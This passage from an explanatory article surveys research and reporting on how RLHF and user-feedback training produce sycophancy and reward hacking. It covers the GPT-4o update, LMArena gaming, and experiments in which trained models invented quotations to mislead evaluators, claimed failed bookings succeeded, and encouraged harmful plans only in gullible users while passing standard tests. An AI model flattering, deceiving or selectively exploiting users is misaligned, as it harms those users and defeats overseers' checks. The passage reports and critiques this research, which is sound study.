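No single feature changed the probability of a win by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthful answers were also more likely to win. So the labels modestly rewarded agreement with the user, and they also rewarded truth. These are associations based on GPT-4's reading of the answers, and answers that agree with the user may also differ in ways that the 23 features don't measure.

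Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favor agreement over truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers that endorsed them, using a reward model to choose the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 preferred these sycophantic answers to a bare correction 95% of the time. The corrections were short and the sycophantic answers were polished and detailed, so length and polish may explain part of this preference. When the correction also explained the user's error, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

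People also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. But the judges were crowd workers who had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions, so the false answers weren't flattering them. When they chose a false answer, it was probably because they couldn't tell it was false, rather than because they enjoyed being agreed with. Either weakness would push a policy towards sycophancy, but the two need different remedies.

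To isolate the reward model's contribution, Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers to the hardest misconceptions from a model told to be sycophantic, then used the Claude 2 reward model to select one. It selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always prefers the truth would have done so about 25% of the time, presumably because no truthful answer was available. So in roughly half of these cases, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available. It performed better when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation, so it could distinguish truthful answers to some extent.

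Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and the repetition of users' errors both increased. But best-of-N sampling from another model, with N up to 32, made its responses less likely to repeat users' errors or adopt their wrong answers. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude only that human preferences are part of the cause.

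These assistants date from 2023. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open checkpoints from five model families, from the base model to the released version, to find where the behaviour originates. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every checkpoint with later training. If some of those later checkpoints had only supervised fine-tuning, as the design suggests, then preference training is not the only cause, and imitating demonstrations may be enough to produce the behaviour. The study tested only open models, so its result may not apply to closed commercial ones.

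Whether this behaviour counts as sycophancy is disputed. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that researchers measure sycophancy in five different ways and don't check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. A user's objection is also some evidence that an answer is wrong, so an assistant should sometimes reconsider. But an assistant that weighed evidence would give up answers it was unsure of more readily than ones it was confident in. Yao and colleagues found that when the user's objection suggests a different answer, most models with later training give up both kinds equally often, which is hard to explain as reasonable deference.

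### Persuasion without correctness

A policy could also learn to make wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with people, using tasks that have known answers. In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter research model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote a solution to a problem, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

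The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one against a reward model fitted to public votes and the other against a reward model fitted to human judgments on the reading task itself. Accuracy barely improved in either version, but raters approved more answers and made more mistakes in judging them.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
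|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing. The evaluators were still making an effort. They used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer than before on the programs. The trained reading model invented quotations and statistics to support its choice, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with few helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on small tests they wrote themselves. One of its programs passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

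If this holds for ordinary RLHF, it is worse than the length bias, because human spot checks would not catch it. But the reading experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that its code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no story at all. The policy therefore lacked the information to answer most questions, and the reward model had no way to check its answers, so training could only reward persuasive arguments. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

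Chandna and colleagues reran the public-votes version with full stories, a newer Llama model and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original set-up the policy had gained reward by losing accuracy, but here it did not, so the effect depended on more than the missing text. Wen's group replied that they had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators can't check everything, although their paper did not mention the limit.

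The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task they found a milder form of the same problem, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short and a cap on output length that may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has shown whether these flaws account for the result. Wen and colleagues' measurements of people still show that a policy trained on a reward that can't detect errors becomes better at getting errors past human judges, but not that this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need, as a competent developer would ensure. Raters who get a few minutes for a long document are partly in the position of a reward model without that information, so the concern remains plausible for hard tasks. Chandna and colleagues accept the general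 risk and say that production systems have already learned to mislead people, though from user feedback (the source of the trouble with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025) rather than paid raters.

The programming task used two simple tests to stand in for a human evaluator. Reward hacking in coding and tool use usually differs because the reward is an automatic check of the work itself. A policy that writes code to fool the check exploits a mistake in a program, and no one's preferences are involved.

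### Winning public votes

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which here estimates the strength of each language model rather than scoring each answer. A high rank brings publicity, so companies have a reason to aim for it. Developers use the votes to advertise their models and to train reward models.

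Voters have some of the same tastes as raters. In 2024 the site's operators introduced style control, which adds terms for style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ · (f_A − f_B) )

Here s is a model's strength, f records features of its answer such as length and the number of lists, and γ is the weight of those features, estimated from all the votes. A model that wins because it writes long, heavily formatted answers then gets a lower s. Like Singhal's buckets, the correction also removes credit for length that was useful. It adjusts only for features the operators thought to include.

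*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to gain rank. Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March. This is a form of best-of-N sampling in which companies select among whole models instead of answers, using public votes instead of a reward model's scores.

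Part of the gain from such selection is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap may reflect both chance and a real difference in what voters liked.

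They also found that access to the site's data helps. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test built to resemble the Arena from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The model seems to have learned to suit one audience, although training on any set of prompts tends to help most with similar prompts.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena, which operates the site, disputes parts of the paper. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points, saying the numbers behind it came from a simulation unrelated to the site. The criticism has some merit, because Singh and colleagues give the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.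 According to The Decoder, LMArena also denies that testing several versions automatically gives an advantage.

The operators add that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, replied that this misses the point, because the company has already used the votes to choose that model. If the published score comes from new votes, the effect of luck in the earlier votes fades over time. Any real appeal to voters' tastes remains, and choosing among dozens of versions favours the ones with that appeal.

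Llama 4 also shows a company tuning a model for leaderboard votes. Meta's Maverick model rose to second place in early April 2025, but users who tried it were puzzled to find it worse than models ranked below it. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, TechCrunch noted at the time that the leaderboard version may have been a slightly different model, "optimized for conversationality", that users could not get.

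The voters may not have made any mistake. They picked whichever of two answers they preferred, and a chatty answer may have been better for their prompts. The ranking misled people because they took it as a measure of general quality and because it described a different model from the one on offer. There is no public account of how Meta tuned the Arena version, so this can't count as a documented case of RLHF exploiting its judges. It does show that a large company would build a separate version of a model to suit the tastes of a particular group of judges when it stood to gain from a good result.

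## What happens when user approval, return visits or clicks become the reward?

A high rank on a public leaderboard brings a company publicity, but clicks, return visits and thumbs-up ratings are more closely tied to its income. Users also provide these signals for free, while raters must be paid. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give both as reasons developers are increasingly interested in training on user feedback, along with the chance to adapt a model to each person's tastes.

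Training on such signals removes a safeguard, because a model that games them also improves the figures that managers watch.

### Clicks in Meta's advertising tool

Meta's Text Generation tool uses a language model to suggest variations on a Facebook advertiser's text, and the advertiser picks up to five versions to run. The tool's first models learned by imitating rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a successor, AdLlama, to write text that more people click on.

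The researchers needed pairs of ads that differed only in their wording to train a reward model. Meta already had these, because advertisers often test several hand-written texts with the same picture, title and target audience. The researchers kept texts with at least 2,000 views and marked the one in each pair with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred, which gave them about 7 million pairs. They then applied ordinary RLHF to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, training a Bradley-Terry reward model and then using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a length penalty. They call the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

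The reward model picked the more-clicked text in only about 57% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Chance explains some of its errors. A text with 2,000 views and a 3% click-through rate gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so when two texts have similar rates, chance often determines which one gets more clicks.

Even this weak reward model changed what people did on Facebook. For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave either AdLlama or the best imitation model to 34,849 American advertisers, who created about 640,000 ad variations. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. This figure covers all their ads that sought a response such as a click or a purchase, including any written without the tool's help. The size of the increase is uncertain. Given the standard error, it could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%,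 and the raw rates, before adjustment for differences between advertisers, were 3.04% and 3.44%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, so they probably liked its suggestions better.

Reward hacking also occurred during training. The reward model's score kept rising, but after a certain point the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues monitored scores from a second reward model, trained on different data, and had people compare some of the output. They then chose a version of the policy from before the decline. Meta had a strong incentive to do this because irrelevant or repetitive text would attract few clicks.

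It has less reason to worry about clicks that don't help the person who clicks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers ultimately want purchases, but say they used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. An ad that overpromises could get more clicks but fewer purchases. Neither clicks nor purchases show whether buyers were glad of what they bought, and the experiment didn't examine that.

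This is strong evidence that a company can train a language model on a business outcome and get more of that outcome from the public. But AdLlama writes advertisements, which people expect to sell them something, whereas a user who asks an assistant whether to replace a laptop expects advice. Jiang and colleagues propose also using the method for customer-support agents, with rewards such as satisfaction scores or the share of problems resolved, which would be closer to the assistant case.

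### Retention at Chai Research

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to raise retention, the share of new users who are still active a given number of days after their first conversation. Measuring retention at day 30 takes a month, so they trained reward models to predict things they could observe immediately, such as whether the user sent another message and whether they pressed the button for a different reply.

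They used these scores to choose among four replies from the chatbot (best-of-N sampling), not to train it. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels. In a 30-day live test, they compared three reward models with a version of the app that had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Rate of requests for a different reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
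| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points. They are also relative, and Irvine and colleagues give no base rate, so an increase of 30.3% could mean that 13 users in 100 came back instead of 10, or 39 instead of 30.

Selecting for longer conversations produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Some of the extra conversation evidently didn't bring people back. This is an example of Goodhart's law involving two business measures, and it suggests that a company has a commercial reason not to maximise time spent.

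Explicit ratings were a poor guide. Users gave 84% of rated messages the full four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. User behaviour was more informative, and an app with millions of users records a lot of it. Each tenfold increase in the number of recorded replies used for training added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and this trend showed no sign of levelling off at 24 million replies.

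The paper is rough in places (some results still have the placeholder "X%"), and most of its authors worked for the company whose product they were testing. They did not measure how users fared. They assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and return, which is reasonable for entertainment but would be a bad assumption for an assistant. In the simplest version of Chai's labels, the last reply before a user leaves counts as a failure. If an assistant's reply fixes a user's slow laptop and the user closes the app, a reward model trained on these labels would learn to give similar replies a low score.

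### Approval and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several weighted reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

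Adding a signal can do this without any change to the existing reward model. Suppose a user proposes a hopeless business idea. The primary reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs data scores the flattering answer three points above the candid one. If the thumbs data has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

(1 − w) · 1 − w · 3 = 1 − 4w

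The candid answer's lead disappears when w reaches 0.25. At w = 0.3, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2 points. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes both answers equally often, the optimal policy, which had favoured candour by 22,000 to one, would now favour flattery by about seven to one. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights, but they show how a fairly small share of the reward can reverse a model's behaviour.

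OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the thumbs signal, so the signal probably contributed to the sycophancy but has not been shown to be the only cause.

None of the tests before release stopped the update. The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm done by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and tracking their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. But OpenAI had just trained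 the model on thumbs ratings, so they were not an independent check, just as the proxy score was not an independent check on a policy in the gold-model experiment.

The test may also have missed how people react to constant flattery. At the time, Fortune quoted a commenter who suggested that flattering answers probably win single comparisons, but that users hate flattery once it is everywhere.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial had responded well. A week later, OpenAI called this the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

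### The reports about HH and LUPO

For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them unnamed. Four said that staff knew the April version as "HH", and that test users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI had hired a firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that by April 2025, how often users returned had become an important measure.

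The article conflicts with OpenAI's account on one point. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. But three unnamed employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a more specific warning than it has admitted.

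Neither OpenAI nor the article indicates that return visits were a training reward. OpenAI used them to help choose which of a handful of finished candidates to release, much as companies chose among private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena. Choosing among a few candidates optimises less strongly than training does, but the candidate here had already been trained on approval, and approval and return visits favoured the same behaviour.

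In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report on the "code red" that OpenAI's chief executive declared in early December. They attribute much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between two answers, a comparison that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Unnamed people involved in model training said that OpenAI called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on such signals improved little on its internal tests of science and reasoning.

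In its post, OpenAI mentions side-by-side choices only as something it measured in A/B tests. If the report about LUPO is accurate, OpenAI had replaced paid raters with ordinary users on a far larger scale than it did with April's thumbs ratings alone.

Another reason to think that the April signal wasn't the only cause is that it can't explain flattery in a model from March. OpenAI said that it had returned users to a version with more balanced responses. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that these included "GG", the March version that OpenAI had returned to. Earlier training on users' choices might explain GG's flattery, though no one has shown that it does.

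### An experiment with simulated users

OpenAI's model flattered nearly everyone, so people noticed within days. Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user feedback could produce behaviour that was harder to notice. They started from an open, safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, users talked with the model and rated its answers thumbs up or thumbs down, and training then made answers like the approved ones more likely. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which, unlike DPO, can learn from ratings of single answers instead of pairs.

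Every user in the experiment was a language model. Williams and colleagues built four environments in which they expected trouble.

| Environment | Situation | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user confides a strong wish to do something harmful, such as using drugs | Encouraged it |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claimed success, talked the user out of the trip or carried on as if nothing had happened |
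| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Left out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | The user's question gives away a political opinion | Agreed strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The original model behaved well in almost all of these situations, and the exceptions were some cases of action advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed it too.

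Not all users would probably reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users respond well to sound advice and left a minority "gameable", meaning harmful answers could win their approval. The background text for gameable users hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the background did not mention gullibility.

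The formula for the optimal policy helps to explain why such a small share is enough. The prompt includes whatever the model can see about the user, and the best answer to one prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt, so the other 98% of users don't enter into it. A smaller share gives the training fewer examples to learn from, but it doesn't change what an ideal learner would end up doing. (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation has a somewhat different objective, but it too can learn different answers for different users.)

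Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of users are gameable and a model gives harmful answers to all of them and no one else, a tester who samples conversations at random will see a problem in about one of every fifty. Williams and colleagues trained models with this share of gameable users, and those models scored the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

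Two remedies had disappointing results. The first, mixing standard safety data into every round, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy was working.

The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In booking assistance, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model instead learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination, and the filter missed this subtler tactic. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still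 learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

How far these results apply to real products depends on the simulated users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made them exploitable, and they acknowledge that the feedback in action advice was unrealistic. The experiment can't show how many real users are gameable, or whether their thumbs ratings would be consistent enough to train on. It does show that if such users exist and the model can tell who they are, training on their approval can teach it to exploit them. The booking case depends least on the simulation, because no one can mark down a lie about a failed booking before finding out that the booking failed.

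Williams and colleagues also point out an advantage of paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users give the feedback, their messages and any memory of earlier conversations provide the model with a great deal of information about them.

### Do people reward agreement?

Sharma and colleagues found that paid raters' choices modestly favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked how people respond when an AI system takes their side in a personal conflict, and whether they then want to use it again.

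They first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

In three experiments, 2,405 Americans received either sycophantic or disapproving responses. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply. In the third, 800 discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of live chat. The sycophantic model in the chat endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

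Participants rated the sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. They were also more convinced that they were right. In the live chat, their conviction was 25% higher than the other group's, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 10% lower.

This suggests a commercial reward for agreement, since a company can earn more from people who keep coming back. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after a single conversation, not actual visits or spending. The employees' account of HH describes real return visits, though only at second hand. The two findings are consistent, and the public reaction to HH suggests that mild agreement attracts people but open flattery eventually puts many of them off.

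Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison, which set agreement against disapproval with no neutral condition. They left one out because participants often read neutral responses as approval. People might like a tactful answer that takes both sides seriously as much as they like a sycophantic one. If so, a company could keep its users without flattering them. In the live chats, no one knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident.

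*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response to the study in the journal *Science*, describes the findings as a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave. That overstates what the experiments show. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to different AI responses, which shows how the responses affect people. They didn't train models on different rewards, so the claim that training on such ratings makes models more sycophantic needs other evidence, such as OpenAI's account of its update.

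### Satisfaction or exploitation?

Companies can reasonably reply that a product is meant to please its users. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". A thumbs-down does usually mean that something went wrong. A developer who disregards what users like has to rely on someone else's taste, and the roughly 40 contractors who trained InstructGPT were hardly better judges of what millions of people want.

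Rewarding user approval is defensible as long as users can judge what they are approving. They can judge whether they like a warm tone, but a user who gives a thumbs up to a false booking confirmation doesn't know it is false, and would withdraw the rating after discovering that the booking didn't exist. One way to distinguish satisfaction from exploitation is therefore to ask whether users would still approve after learning what the model had done and how things had turned out. A developer could partly measure this by asking for a second rating a week later, or by comparing clicks on an ad with the refunds that followed. If training raises the first rating but lowers the second, the model is exploiting its users.

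Return visits are harder to interpret, because people return both to things that help them and to habits they would rather quit. MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse wellbeing, but the researchers stress that this is a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use ChatGPT more. To find out, a developer could randomly assign people to two versions of a model and measure something other than use, such as loneliness or whether people made up after a quarrel. In a small version of this test, Cheng and colleagues found that people's ratings rose as their willingness to make amends fell.

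Averages can also hide serious harm to a small share of users. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put that at 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their condition, but an update could make it worse for all of them without noticeably changing the average satisfaction score. A company would have to look at these users separately to detect the harm.

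Commercial pressure continued after the withdrawal of HH. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October 2025, according to four unnamed employees, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

GPT-4o kept a loyal following. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Many of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold. They had used GPT-4o for a long time and its flattery was public knowledge, so their approval was fairly well informed. That counts in favour of leaving them the choice. But people who had become dependent on the model would have protested too, and usage figures don't distinguish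 dependence from informed approval. Asking them again some months after the retirement, once the habit had faded, would be a better test.

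## Who shapes what paid raters prefer?

Paid raters don't grow attached to the chatbot they judge, and they usually read conversations they took no part in, so their labels avoid some of the problems of user approval. But the company that needs the labels also recruits the raters, writes their instructions, chooses the prompts, checks the work and decides who stays. Most of this happens before a rater has an opinion about any particular answer.

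### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues discuss whom they were aligning the model to in a section of their InstructGPT paper. They write that their raters' preferences depended partly on the instructions, on who gave them, and on being paid for the work. They name OpenAI's customers as a third source of preferences, besides the raters and OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI found the roughly 40 raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters of those were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis (22% each), followed by Americans (17%). To save money, OpenAI had only one rater label most comparisons, so the data usually can't show whether a second rater would have disagreed.

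The researchers influenced the ratings through their instructions and through a shared chat room where they answered raters' questions about difficult cases. For the training data, they told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers "really care about". A rater who followed both sets of instructions could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders without changing their opinion of either.

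InstructGPT's habit of hedging may be an unintended effect of one instruction to its raters. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. OpenAI had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters therefore favoured answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference. They didn't test this by training a second model on labels collected under different instructions.

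Customers contributed through their prompts. Most prompts came from the Playground, a web page where people could try OpenAI's models, with at most 200 from any one user. Access depended on a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, so early customers were more likely to have ties to the company. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that a customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use its product. They give the example of a customer that wants a model to maximise the time people spend on its platform. The raters could not see where an answer would appear, so they could not notice such a conflict.

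The choice of prompts affects the labels even if every rater is impartial, because raters judge only responses to the prompts they are given. If the prompts ask which laptop to buy but rarely whether to buy one, the labels will contain little evidence that keeping the old laptop can be the better answer.

### Screening, checks and pay

Before hiring its raters, OpenAI tested how often candidates agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank several answers to a prompt. The rough pass mark was 75% agreement on each test. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, for which the target score was 6 out of 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers used their own judgment to make the final choice.

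A company needs some such test to exclude careless people. But a test of agreement can't distinguish a careless candidate from a careful one with different tastes. Suppose it has 50 comparisons and a strict pass mark of 75%, and two equally careful groups apply in equal numbers. Some of the comparisons turn on taste, and one group shares the researchers' taste while the other doesn't, so their chances of agreeing on any comparison are 80% and 70%. About 81% of the first group will pass, but only about 22% of the second. An evenly divided pool of applicants has become a team in which the researchers' taste leads by nearly four to one. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's own pass marks were softer.)

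OpenAI's data give some reason to think that its screening had a smaller effect. A second group of raters, who came from the same vendors but took no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. They also agreed with one another slightly more, 77.3% of the time against 72.6%. Screening therefore did not create the preference for InstructGPT. But it was an easy comparison, between a model trained to follow instructions and one that was not, so we can't tell much from it about finer questions, such as whether the two groups would have differed over the laptop.

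Companies keep checking contractors' work after hiring them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* summarises documents and interviews obtained by the news site 404 Media in September 2026. Some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Reviewers audit other contractors' work, and workers said that people are regularly removed for using AI to do their work. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work, and they must not tell contractors why they suspect AI use.

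OpenAI has a good reason for this ban: a rater who asks a chatbot for help passes on the chatbot's biases, such as the bias toward flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in commercial models. If thousands of raters consulted the same chatbot, their labels would all be biased in the same direction. Still, audits of any kind give contractors a reason to submit the ratings they think a reviewer expects. Companies have not released the data needed to determine whether contractors do this, or how often.

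Hourly pay for this work is often well above the minimum wage. xAI offered $35 to $65 an hour in 2025, according to Futurism's *Fire in the Hole*, and some OpenAI assignments reportedly pay more than $50. In OpenAI's 2022 survey, 17 of 19 respondents agreed their pay was fair. Good pay may make raters more careful, but it also gives them more to lose by disagreeing with the client.

But the company's control over the labels is incomplete. A contractor who had trained models for several firms told 404 Media that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Random choices only dilute the data, and deliberately bad ones work against the instructions without favouring any product. Other raters set aside their own preferences for better reasons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments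 in which people who believed they were teaching a machine sometimes overrode their own judgments to give it better norms.

Working conditions might also bias the labels. Raters who spend weeks reading distressing material may begin to prefer different answers, and if many of them work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, so the shifts would not average out. This is a hypothesis from 2026, and no measurements support it yet.

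### How far can a company move a rater's choices?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this directly, for a benign purpose. Every RLHF method assumes a rule for how people's values determine their choices, and it learns the wrong values if people follow a different rule. Researchers usually address this by looking for a rule that describes people's choices more accurately, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow the assumed rule.

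Their participants judged short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Everyone learned this scoring first and controlled the vehicle on practice maps, so the groups did not differ in what they had been told to value. Two rules for comparing paths then give different results:

partial return = Σ r_t

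regret = Σ [ V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t) ]

The partial return of a path is the sum of the points r_t that the vehicle collects along it. Regret measures how much the vehicle's decisions reduce the total it could attain. It compares V\*(s_t), the best total still attainable from position s_t, with Q\*(s_t, a_t), the best total attainable after making move a_t from there. A path that collects coins while wandering away from the goal can rank above another path by partial return but below it by regret.

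The researchers tried three interventions. In the first, they showed the partial return or regret beside each path, without telling participants to use the number. In the second, they taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and use it to choose. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that fitted the intended rule, first in the control group and then in the intervention group.

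| Intervention | Participants per group | Choices that fit partial return | Choices that fit regret |
|---|---|---|---|
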